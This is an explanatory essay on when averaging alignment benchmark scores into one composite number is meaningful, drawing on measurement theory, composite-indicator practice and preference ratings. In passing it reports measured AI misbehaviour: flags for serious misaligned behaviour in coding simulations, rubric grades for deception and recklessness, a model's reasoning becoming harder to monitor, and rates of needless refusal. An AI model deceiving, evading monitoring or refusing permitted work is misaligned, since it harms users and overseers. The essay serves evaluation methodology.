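# When averaging alignment benchmark scores into one number is meaningful

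## What a composite alignment score is and what it is used to claim

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, a language model the company released in September 2026, as "better aligned" than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Alignment here means, roughly, that a model does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. For example, an aligned model refuses to help with serious harm, is honest about its own work, and leaves alone files that nobody asked it to touch. No single test covers all of this, so developers and outside testers run many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) and then either combine the results into one number or summarize them in a verdict like OpenAI's.

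A composite score is one number computed from several component scores, each of which is a model's result on one benchmark. For example, the Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages scores on six tests for high-risk behavior and ranks models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

The demand for a single number comes mostly from people with a decision to make. A company that needs a model for its help desk has to pick one, however many tests it looks at, and Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, offers the Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026) to help with that choice. Developers also want to know whether this week's version of a model is better than last week's. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download), describes using an overall score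 to compare variants and as a "hill-climbing target", a number the engineers tried to increase. Developers must also decide when to release a model. OpenAI now runs a "blocking" alignment evaluation before its own staff may use a new model, and that evaluation has to end in a yes or a no.

Statisticians have argued about composite scores for decades, mostly over rankings of countries. The standard reference is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. It quotes a description of two camps, aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators think a single summary number can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of the press and policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a well-chosen set of separate indicators, because they regard the weights in any index as arbitrary. The handbook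 doesn't settle the dispute, but one drawback it lists applies directly to safety, which is that a composite can hide a serious failing in one dimension. For example, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* ranks models by their average safe rate over several benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 comes first with 91.59%. The averages alone don't show that Qwen3-VL, one of the other models tested, scored only 45.00% on the bias benchmark BBQ.

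### From test items to a published comparison

To get from a test to a claim, people have to choose the test items, how to compute the component scores, how to normalize and weight them, what rule to combine them with, and finally what comparison to publish.

Test items are the individual prompts, conversations or simulated jobs. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, marks each response, and the marks add up to the component score. The marking procedure can change the score substantially even when the questions stay the same. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, examines two ways to mark a multiple-choice question. One ranks the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers, and the other extracts an answer from the model's written reply. On a task about identifying who carried out an attack, scores under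 different scoring rules differed by up to 70 percentage points across the ten models audited. Results obtained in incompatible ways can still all be reported as percentages, and averaging them makes the incompatibility hard to see.

Normalization means rescaling component scores to a shared range, such as 0 to 1, before combining them. It is needed because one benchmark may report a percentage and another a rating in the thousands. Reflection AI's method is a good one to follow in detail, since the company published every step. For each evaluation *e* the engineers picked a lower reference score *f* and an upper reference score *h*, and turned model *m*'s raw score *s* into

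$$z_{m,e} = \frac{s_{m,e} - f_e}{h_e - f_e}$$

The lower reference represents a model that Reflection AI wanted at least to match, and the upper one represents a stronger model that served as the current target. Suppose the references on some benchmark are 60 and 80. A raw score of 75 then becomes 0.75, and a raw score of 85 becomes 1.25 because Reflection AI keeps values outside the range. If the upper reference later rises to 90, the model that scored 75 drops to 0.5 even though it hasn't changed. Reflection AI updated its upper references as stronger models appeared, and it warns that overall scores are directly comparable only under the same set of references.

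Weighting settles how much each component counts, and the combining rule is the formula that merges them. Reflection AI sorted its benchmarks into categories such as instruction-following and safety, averaged the normalized scores within each category, and then averaged the categories:

$$\text{overall}_m = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} z_{m,k,i} \right)$$

Here *K* is the number of categories, *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of evaluations in category *k*, and *z<sub>m,k,i</sub>* is model *m*'s normalized score on the *i*-th of them. Every category has the same weight, but individual benchmarks have different weights when categories differ in size. With four categories, a benchmark alone in its category has a quarter of the total weight, while one that shares its category with four others has a twentieth. Because the rule is an average, a high score on one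 benchmark can make up for a low score on another. Scoring each model by its worst component would prevent this, and could well rank the models differently from the same data.

Comparing two models by their overall scores raises two doubts. The first is whether the gap between them is more than luck. To check this, Reflection AI recomputed the overall score 10,000 times on tasks redrawn at random from the originals. The resulting confidence interval reflects chance in the selection of tasks but, as Reflection AI points out, not systematic grading errors or uncertainty about the reference scores. The second doubt is about what the score measures. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, starts from the observation that a benchmark result is narrow, for instance that a model answered 430 of 500 questions. People who use the number to deploy a model, rank laboratories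 or certify a system as safe interpret it as a measure of a hidden property. More questions and tighter error bars improve the estimate of performance on that kind of question, but they do not show that the benchmark tracks the property.

### Three families of component

Most alignment benchmarks produce a pass or refusal rate, a head-to-head preference result or a rubric grade.

A pass rate is the share of items on which a model behaved acceptably. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes one example, a set of 450 prompts. Some are harmless but sound dangerous (a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be one), and others are unsafe prompts that look similar. Each response counts as correct or incorrect, and the component score is the fraction correct. The set includes both kinds because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the unsafe prompts alone. For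 the same reason, developers often publish two rates, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely and the share of harmless requests that it needlessly refused. Higher is better for the first and lower is better for the second, so anyone who combines them has to reverse the direction of one first.

Preference results come from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. For its in-house "arena", Reflection AI calibrated a judge model against human choices, then had it compare each candidate's answers with those of six other models on 455 open-ended prompts. The company used the wins and losses to fit a Bradley–Terry rating for each model. The difference between two models' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Reflection AI set the rating of GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, at 1,000. Beam scored about 1,044, which predicts that it would beat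 GLM 5.2 56.5% of the time. Human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time, so the prediction was accurate for that pair.

A rubric score is a grade that a person or a model gives a response using written criteria. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, relies heavily on rubric scores. In its behavioral audit, one AI model probes the model under test in about 4,100 sessions, and a separate judge model scores the behavior on several dozen dimensions, with a maximum score of 10. The judge applies nearly every dimension to every transcript, so a conversation about personal finance is also graded for harmful sexual content. Anthropic therefore cautions that the absolute values partly reflect the mix of scenarios and are hard to interpret, and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

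One of these dimensions, "misaligned behavior", covers many kinds of concerning conduct. It is a single grade but functions much like a composite, because the judge model has to weigh deception, recklessness and cooperation with misuse against each other without an explicit formula. Grades from different rubrics are also not automatically comparable. In a different set of tests, on long conversations about risky subjects, Anthropic graded each risk area by its own rubric and tells readers not to compare scores across areas.

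### Three models and no clear winner

The example from here on uses three invented models, A, B and C. Each model has one component score from each of the three families, and higher is better on every component.

| Model | Safety pass rate | Preference rating | Rubric grade (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 1400 | 7.0 |
| B | 90% | 1440 | 7.4 |
| C | 80% | 1300 | 8.0 |

The easiest way to rank models would be by dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Someone who accepts the components can then rank the dominant model higher without deciding how much each component matters. No model in the example dominates another. A beats B on safety but loses on preference and the rubric. A beats C on safety and preference but has a lower rubric grade, and the same is true of B compared with C.

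So any full ranking of the three has to trade components off against each other. Ranking A above B means holding that six percentage points of safety outweigh 40 rating points and 0.4 of a grade together. Ranking B above C means holding that ten percentage points of safety and 140 rating points outweigh 0.6 of a grade, and a person who cared only about what the rubric measures would still choose C. Each trade implies an exchange rate, which is the number of points on one component that offset one point on another. Some composites get their exchange rates from outside. Gross domestic product adds up cars and haircuts, and the European Commission handbook notes that its weights reflect relative prices. Percentage points of safe refusals have no market price, so the builder of an alignment composite has to supply the rate, knowingly or not.

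The same situation occurs with real models. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. It refused 0% of benign requests, against 0.09% for Opus 5, so each model did better on one measure. Whether such a trade-off exists can depend on the test setting. In Anthropic's consumer app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, Fable 5.1 did better on both measures, with 99.53% against 98.54% on harmful requests and needless refusals of 0.34% against 0.47%, although the error margins on the refusals just overlap.

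Developers sometimes claim dominance outright. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it got better at both handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals. This claim is strong because it needs no exchange rate between the components, but it covers only those two. OpenAI's overview also reports that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor for misbehavior, so Astra would no longer dominate if monitorability were added as a third component.

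### Four claims people make from one number

People use a composite score to make several different claims, listed below from least to most demanding. Each claim requires something that the earlier ones do not.

The claim "A ranks above B" uses only the order of the scores. Anthropic makes a claim of this type when it calls Mythos 5.1 a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior but an improvement on Mythos 5, although "slight" also describes the size of the difference. For a composite, the order has to stay the same under the other choices its builder could reasonably have made. Where no model dominates, those choices include the exchange rates.

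The claim that A's lead over B exceeds B's lead over C requires gaps in different parts of the scale to be comparable. In the example's safety column, A leads B by six points and B leads C by ten, so B's lead is larger in points. But A fails on 4% of items, B on 10% and C on 20%. A's failure rate is therefore 60% lower than B's, while B's is 50% lower than C's, so A's lead is larger by that measure. Claims about the size of a lead are common in announcements. In a passage quoted in the summary *Section 4a*, Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date "by a significant margin", and whether a margin is significant depends on how it compares with other margins.

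The claim "A improved by five points" needs a unit that stays constant and that readers can interpret. Percentage points on a single benchmark meet these requirements reasonably well. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below Opus 5 on harmful requests, which means between one and two more bad responses per hundred prompts. But tests change over time, and Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because of routine updates to its evaluations. Composite points are harder to interpret because their size also depends on the reference scores. With the invented references of 60 and 80, a rise in the raw score from 70 to 75 adds 0.25 to the normalized score. If the upper reference moves to 90, the same rise adds about 0.17.

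The claim that "A is twice as safe as B" requires a scale whose zero means none of the thing being measured. Counts have such a zero. When OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it found roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol received. This ratio is meaningful for the number of flags, but it does not show that Astra is twice as aligned. Reflection AI's overall score is a composite that lacks such a zero. A model scores zero on a component when it exactly matches the lower reference, which is one particular model's result. A variant that scores 0.8 on that component is therefore twice as far above that result as a variant that scores 0.4, and a different choice of lower reference would change the ratio.

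## Which statements about scores survive a change of scale

Claims other than ratios can also depend on an arbitrary reference point, because every score reflects decisions about numbering, such as where to put zero and how large a difference one point represents. To test whether a claim depends on those decisions, measurement theorists check whether it stays true under every renumbering that preserves the information the scale carries.

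The test grew out of a debate about whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science argued over the question for seven years in the 1930s, using a loudness scale developed by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens as its test case. Its 19 members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. One of them held that a law relating sensation to a physical stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, took a more liberal view and defined measurement as assigning numerals to things by a rule. He observed that different rules produce different kinds of scale. We can identify the kind by asking how the numbers could change and still serve the same purpose.

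### Scale types

Length is the simplest case. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, whose *Foundations of Measurement* (1971) gave the representational theory of measurement its standard mathematical form, start from what people can do with rods. They can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and they can lay two end to end to make a longer one. A length scale *φ* is an assignment of numbers that mirrors both facts. The longer rod gets the larger number, and the number for the joined rod is the sum of the other two:

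$$\varphi(a \circ b) = \varphi(a) + \varphi(b)$$

Meters and feet both satisfy this. Squared meters do not, because two one-meter rods would each get 1 and the joined rod would get 4 instead of 2. The mathematician Otto Hölder proved that any two scales that satisfy both conditions differ only by a positive multiplier. A permissible transformation is a renumbering that keeps all the information in the scale, so for length it is multiplication by a positive constant. Stevens called such a scale a ratio scale.

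Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit carries less information, because the zero is a convention as well as the unit. The conversion is *F* = (9/5)*C* + 32, and any change of the form *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, is permissible. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, work through the consequences. (IR is information retrieval, the study of search engines.) A day at 20°C has twice the number of a day at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same days are 68° and 50°, a ratio of 1.36. Differences behave better. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. In general, the ratio of two differences does not depend on *a* or *b*:

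$$\frac{(a x_1 + b) - (a x_2 + b)}{(a x_3 + b) - (a x_4 + b)} = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{x_3 - x_4}$$

A scale with this property is an interval scale. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, carries only an order, so any increasing function is permissible, including squaring positive scores or stretching the top of the range. A nominal scale uses numbers only as labels, as on football shirts, so any relabeling is permissible if different things keep different labels. On an absolute scale, such as a count of flagged coding tasks, neither the zero nor the unit is arbitrary, so no renumbering is permissible. Later writers added this scale to Stevens's four.

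### Meaningful statements

A statement about scores is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no permissible transformation of the scale changes whether it is true. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Measurement of Pollution* (Roberts, 2009) gives the example "I weigh 1000 times what the Statue of Liberty weighs", which is false in both kilograms and pounds. By contrast, "today's high was five percent above yesterday's" is meaningless in everyday temperature units, since a rise from 20°C to 21°C is 5% in Celsius but under 3% in Fahrenheit.

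The table lists what each scale type allows. Each row also allows everything in the rows above it.

| Scale type | Permissible transformation | Example | Permitted summary | Permitted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabeling | Shirt numbers | Most common value | A and B are the same or different |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Mineral hardness | Median, percentiles | A is above B |
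| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Celsius temperature | Arithmetic mean | A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Length | Geometric mean | A is twice B |
| Absolute | None | Number of flagged tasks | Any of the above | A exceeds B by five |

On an interval scale, the claim that "A improved by five points" depends on the unit, because the five can become nine or fifty under another one. Marchant, a decision theorist, follows an earlier remark by Roberts that a statement should either hold on every permissible scale or specify its scale. By this rule, "five degrees warmer" has to be written as, for example, "five degrees Celsius warmer". For a composite, specifying the scale means publishing the unit of every component, the weights and any reference scores, and the claim then holds only for a composite built that way.

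Comparing the means of ordinal scores can give a different result when the categories are relabeled, even if their order stays the same. Roberts imagines experts who rate machines from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). One group of machines gets 5, 3 and 1, with a mean of 3. A second group gets 4, 4 and 2, with a mean of 3.33, so it is louder on average. If we replace the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100, the order is unchanged, but the first group now has the higher mean, 65 against 63.33. The second group has the higher median under both codings, 4 against 3 and then 75 against 65. Anyone who believes that the five categories are evenly spaced can reject the second coding, as Roberts acknowledges, but that person is then claiming an interval scale and needs a reason for the claim.

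### Why sums need a shared unit

Suppose model A has component scores *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub> and model B has *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>n</sub>, and someone claims that A's sum exceeds B's. Let all the components have the same unit but separate, arbitrary zeros. A permissible renumbering then replaces each score on component *i* by *a* times the score plus *b<sub>i</sub>*, and the gap between the two sums becomes

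$$\sum_i (a x_i + b_i) - \sum_i (a y_i + b_i) = a \sum_i (x_i - y_i)$$

Both models receive the same *b<sub>i</sub>* on each component, so these terms cancel when we subtract one total from the other. The new gap is the old gap multiplied by a positive number, so whichever model was ahead is still ahead. The same proof covers the arithmetic mean, which is the sum divided by *n*, and a weighted sum if the weights stay fixed.

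If each component has its own unit *a<sub>i</sub>*, the gap becomes

$$\sum_i a_i (x_i - y_i)$$

and the multiplier no longer comes out in front. The units now act as weights. If A leads on some components and B on others, a large enough *a<sub>i</sub>* on one of A's strong components puts A ahead, and a large enough one on one of B's puts B ahead. The order is safe under every choice of units only if one model dominates the other or the two tie on everything.

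No model dominates in the running example, and changing the units alone can put any of the three first. Here are the sums of the pass rate, preference rating and rubric grade in three sets of units.

| Units | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in percent, rating in points | 1,503.0 | 1,537.4 | 1,388.0 | B |
| Pass rate in percent, rating in hundreds of points | 117.0 | 111.8 | 101.0 | A |
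| Pass rate as a fraction, rating in thousands of points | 9.36 | 9.74 | 10.10 | C |

The average in the first row is clearly flawed, because the rating outweighs all the other components. Rescaling each component to run from 0 to 1 removes the visible mismatch, but this is itself a choice of the *a<sub>i</sub>* and still needs a justification.

Even a shared unit may not be enough to make a total useful. Roberts describes an air pollution index from the early 1970s that added the masses of different pollutants. Every component was a mass, so statements about the order of the totals were meaningful. By this index, transportation caused more than half of all air pollution, and carbon monoxide made up more than half of emissions. But a gram of carbon monoxide does much less harm than a gram of nitrogen oxides. US health-based limits for a 24-hour period allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide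 and only 330 of nitrogen oxides. When researchers divided each mass by its limit before adding, carbon monoxide fell to just over 2% of the total. Transportation remained the largest source but fell below half, and stationary fuel combustion dropped from second place to fourth.

Both indexes pass the test of meaningfulness, but they disagree because one measures mass and the other is meant to measure harm. Even the second can be challenged, because it treats five pollutants at 20% of their harmful levels as equal to one pollutant at 100%. Similarly, when two benchmarks both report percentages, a percentage point on one may matter far more than a percentage point on the other.

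### Products and the geometric mean

Multiplying component scores removes the problem of units. If every score is positive and each component has its own *a<sub>i</sub>*, then

$$\prod_i a_i x_i = \Big(\prod_i a_i\Big) \prod_i x_i$$

Multiplying each benchmark's scores by its own positive constant *a<sub>i</sub>* changes both models' products by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The geometric mean is the *n*-th root of the product, so it gives the same order. This also follows from the result for sums, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Multiplying a score by *a<sub>i</sub>* adds log *a<sub>i</sub>* to its logarithm, so a separate change of unit for each benchmark becomes a separate change of zero, which doesn't affect the order of the sums.

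Computer engineers needed this result in the 1980s. They timed several machines on a set of benchmark programs, divided each time by a reference machine's time, and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned against using the arithmetic mean for these ratios in *How not to lie with statistics* and recommended the geometric mean instead. Their example, which Roberts reproduces, has three machines (R, M and Z) and five programs. The table gives the arithmetic mean of each machine's relative running times, so the lowest number in a row marks the fastest machine.

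| Reference machine | R | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| M | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Z | 1.50 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Every machine comes first when it is the reference, but the geometric mean ranks Z first, M a close second and R last in all three rows. This is because changing the reference machine only changes the unit on each program.

This does not prove that Z is the best machine to buy. If all five times are in the same unit, their sum is also meaningful, and it is 34,362 for M, 40,787 for R and 66,708 for Z. Z is very quick on one short program but very slow on the longest, so a buyer who runs each program equally often would wait almost twice as long with Z as with M. Rankings by the sum and by the geometric mean both survive the relevant changes of unit, but the sum compares total running time, while the geometric mean compares the average ratio between the machines'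 times.

Aczel and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, studied which formulas can merge several scores when only their scale types are known. In many cases only the arithmetic mean meets the conditions, and in even more cases only the geometric mean does. Roughly, the arithmetic mean results when scores share a unit but have separate zeros, and the geometric mean results when scores are on ratio scales with separate units. A related paper, *Determining merged relative scores*, shows that a continuous composite keeps its order under all separate changes of unit only if it is a monotone function of a weighted product. For scores on a common ordinal scale, Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, rule out the arithmetic mean and allow the median.

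Moving a scale's zero can change which of two geometric means is higher. Ferrante and colleagues give five temperatures for Paris (2, 2, 4, 8 and 36°C) and five for Rome (1, 2, 4, 15 and 34°C). Paris has the lower arithmetic mean in both Celsius (10.4 against 11.2) and Fahrenheit (50.72 against 52.16). But its geometric mean is higher than Rome's in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) and lower in Fahrenheit (46.74 against 48.17). The Celsius result can't be justified by saying that geometric means reward gains at the low end, where Paris's 2 is double Rome's 1, because both the doubling and the result disappear in Fahrenheit.

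The same thing happens to models A, B and C. The products of their raw scores are 940,800 for A, 959,040 for B and 832,000 for C, so B comes first. Adding 10,000 to every preference rating doesn't change the differences between ratings, so every predicted win rate stays the same. But the products become 7,660,800 for A, 7,619,040 for B and 7,232,000 for C, so A comes first. The ranking changes because products depend on percentage leads, and the addition shrinks B's 40-point lead over A in ratings from 2.9% to 0.35%. A's lead on the safety benchmark is still 6.7%, which is now enough to outweigh B's advantages on the other two.

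The extra 10,000 would not have affected the sum, but the sum depends on the units. So neither rule protects a composite whose components have arbitrary units and arbitrary zeros.

### Whether scale type should restrict statistics

Stevens used his classification to set a rule about which statistics researchers may use, then softened it in the same article. He wrote that most scales in psychology are ordinal, so strictly speaking psychologists should not compute means from them. But he admitted that this "illegal" practice often gives fruitful results, and thought that outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. He advised caution, since such means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

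Frederic Lord attacked Stevens's rule in 1953 with a story about football shirts. A machine dispenses shirt numbers, the first-year players complain that theirs are too low, and a statistician averages the numbers to see whether chance could explain it. Shirt numbers are a standard example of a nominal scale, so the rule should forbid averaging them. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". Scholten and Borsboom later found a flaw in the example, which Ferrante and colleagues recount. The statistician wants to know whether somebody has tampered with the machine. The numbers measure that property of the machine on an interval scale, so averaging them was legitimate under Stevens's rule.

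Many statisticians still disliked the rule. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson objected to software that used Stevens's types to guide analysis, because it ignored both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. More usefully, Adams, Fagot and Robinson argued in 1965 that no calculation is improper in itself, and that the restriction applies to the statements people make from it. David Hand also emphasized what people want to infer in his *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996). On this view, anyone may average ordinal grades, but the average becomes a problem when someone uses it to say that one model is better than another and a recoding of the same grades would reverse the verdict.

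Search engine researchers have recently debated this in more detail, over a metric called reciprocal rank. An engine scores 1 if the first useful result is at the top of the page, 1/2 if it is in second place, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on, with 0 if no useful result appears. Researchers average these scores over many queries to compare engines. In 2017, Norbert Fuhr listed this averaging as a mistake, because slipping from first place to second lowers the score by 1/2, as much as slipping from second place to no useful result. He concluded that the metric is only ordinal.

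Fuhr, Ferrante and Ferro then tested how much the spacing matters. They listed all the values that a metric can take, replaced them with evenly spaced values in the same order, and repeated standard comparisons between search systems. For a metric with eight possible values, the new values are multiples of 1/7. The order of the average scores changed in some cases. On average, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly also changed, with some differences becoming significant and others no longer significant. This large effect shows that the conclusions depended on the spacing, but not that even spacing is correct.

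Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, made roughly this objection. He argues that assigning numbers to categories is legitimate if something outside the data fixes those numbers. Academic ranks are ordinal, but a university that pays its four ranks $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week can meaningfully average its salaries. If market research found that users would pay 1 cent for a page with the first useful result at the top, half a cent if it came second and a third of a cent if it came third, then reciprocal rank would measure value in money. Even spacing also involves an assumption about users, that moving the first useful result from rank 99 to rank 100 is as bad as moving it from rank 1 to rank 2, which Moffat finds implausible.

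Moffat concedes that if the analyst is free to choose the numbers, the mean has little meaning, because different numbers could give a different outcome. He asks people to choose the numbers before they look at the results. He also agrees that averages from two different metrics are not comparable, and that being able to average a metric does not justify using every statistical test on it.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, replied that Moffat had confused "meaningful" in the everyday sense of "sensible" with invariance under permissible transformations. They insisted that a good reason for choosing some numbers does not make them an interval scale, that the formal axioms require even spacing, and that neither the salaries nor reciprocal rank qualifies. But they agreed that user satisfaction is the ultimate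 goal of the measurement. They said that their procedure does not make a metric a more defensible measure of usefulness, and that others may find better solutions.

Moffat seems to have the stronger argument about salaries. Pay in dollars is on a ratio scale even if a university uses only four unevenly spaced amounts, just as the five Paris temperatures are unevenly spaced points on an interval scale. If one university's average pay is higher than another's in dollars, it is also higher in euros when both are converted at the same rate. His critics are right that average pay does not describe academic rank. Reciprocal rank is harder to defend than pay, because the market research in Moffat's example is imaginary. Without such evidence, the claim that the metric measures usefulness on an interval scale is an assumption about users. The exchange did not end in agreement, and *Categorical, Ratio,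 and Professorial Data* (2023) later defended reciprocal rank again.

Stephen Robertson had earlier suggested transforming the scores in several plausible ways to see whether the conclusion holds, a check that both sides can accept. The conclusion did not hold in one of his examples, where a search technique called blind feedback raised the arithmetic mean of a standard precision metric but lowered the geometric mean. Robertson saw no basis for calling either mean correct unless somebody could justify the spacing of the scores, and he concluded that the two means were measuring different things.

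## What win rates and preference ratings measure

In the running example, model A has a preference rating of 1,400 and model B has 1,440. Neither rating means much alone, but the 40-point difference predicts how often people will prefer B's answers to A's. Preference ratings therefore have a clearer unit than most alignment scores. But rating differences have this meaning only under certain assumptions about the votes, and averaging ratings can rank models differently than averaging the underlying win rates.

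### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each competitor *i* a positive strength *s<sub>i</sub>*. The chance that *i* beats *j* is its share of their combined strength, *s<sub>i</sub>*/(*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*), so the odds of a win are *s<sub>i</sub>* to *s<sub>j</sub>*. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the logarithmic scale that Arpad Elo popularized for chess, with *R<sub>i</sub>* = 400 log<sub>10</sub> *s<sub>i</sub>* plus a constant. The formula then becomes

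$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

To fit the model, a program searches for the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. The gap between two ratings then predicts a win rate.

| Rating gap | Predicted win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 40 | 55.7% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 99.0% |

So B should beat A about 56% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so somebody has to choose the zero point. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a website where visitors vote between anonymous answers from two models. It set the rating of the model Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114 and placed all the others relative to it (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

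The number 400 is also a convention, but once a leaderboard adopts it, a gap of 400 points always stands for odds of ten to one. The only permissible transformation is then adding a constant to every rating, so it is meaningful to say that B leads A by 40 points, but not that B's rating is 3% higher than A's. Readers need to know the convention to convert a gap into a win rate. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) gives 53% as the win rate for a 50-point gap, but the formula gives 57%. Replacing the 10 in the formula with *e*, the base of natural logarithms, produces the paper's figure.

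### Win rates against a baseline

Many testers skip the ratings and report how often each model beats one fixed opponent, the baseline. With 22 models, one of them the baseline, this takes 21 pairings instead of the 231 needed to compare them all with each other. But the resulting win rates depend on the baseline. With C (rated 1,300) as the baseline, the formula predicts 64.0% for A and 69.1% for B, a lead of five percentage points. With a much weaker baseline, rated 900, it predicts 94.7% and 95.7%, a lead of one percentage point, although the gap between the two ratings is still 40. The same rating gap produces a smaller difference in win rates when they are near 100%, or near 0% with a very strong baseline.

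*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of baseline affects the ranking. Five judge models compared 22 models in every possible pairing on 750 prompts, about 866,000 judgments in all. The paper then compared the ranking from each single baseline with the full ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With one of the judges, the ranking from a mid-table baseline, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.957, while the ranking from the strongest model, o3, scored 0.818. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every rival, so using it as the baseline gave no information from those prompts about how the rivals compared with each other.

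If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, every baseline would still rank the models in the same order, apart from chance, because a model with a higher rating would have a higher win rate against any baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings.

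### Two averages of the same results

The choice between win rates and ratings matters most when someone averages over categories of prompt. Suppose a tester compares each of two models, X and Y, with the same baseline in two categories. The tester converts a win rate *p* into a rating gap by inverting the formula, which gives 400 log<sub>10</sub>(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| | First category | Second category | Average |
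|---|---|---|---|
| X: win rate | 99% | 50% | 74.5% |
| Y: win rate | 80% | 76% | 78.0% |
| X: rating gap over baseline | 798.3 | 0.0 | 399.1 |
| Y: rating gap over baseline | 240.8 | 200.2 | 220.5 |

Y leads on the average win rate and X leads on the average rating gap. (The average here is over win rates against one baseline. It is not the "mean win rate" that some leaderboards compute from the share of other models a model outscores on each benchmark.)

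The average win rate shows how often a user would prefer the model to the baseline if half the prompts came from each category. Y does better on this measure, which makes sense to use when, for example, the baseline is the assistant a company already uses and might replace.

The average rating gap instead reflects the geometric mean of the odds of winning. X's odds are 99 to 1 in one category and 1 to 1 in the other, which gives a geometric mean of about 10 to 1. Y's odds of 4 to 1 and 3.2 to 1 give about 3.6 to 1. A stronger baseline takes the same number of points from both models in each category, so it does not affect this comparison, but it can change which model has the higher average win rate. If the tester switched to a baseline 400 points stronger in both categories, X's win rates would be 91% and 9% and Y's would be 29% and 24%, so X would lead on average win rate too, by 50% to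 26%.

Neither average directly shows which model people would prefer. If the Bradley–Terry model holds within each category, X would beat Y 96% of the time in the first category and 24% in the second, or 60% overall, even though Y beats the original baseline more often.

The weakness of the average rating gap is that it magnifies small differences in win rate near 100%. If X had lost two of 100 comparisons in the first category instead of one, its rating gap there would be 122 points smaller, and if it had lost none, the gap would be infinite. One more loss in the second category would lower the gap there by about seven points. A tester who averages rating gaps also treats a rise from 50% to 91% as equal to a rise from 91% to 99%, and would need a reason to think the two are worth the same to users.

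### One strength per model

A leaderboard that pooled both categories and fitted one rating to each model would place Y 34 points above X, because Y's pooled win rate is 78% and X's is 74.5%. Those ratings would predict that Y wins 55% of their direct contests, when Y would win 40%. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one strength per model is enough to predict every pairing, and this fails when models are good at different things.

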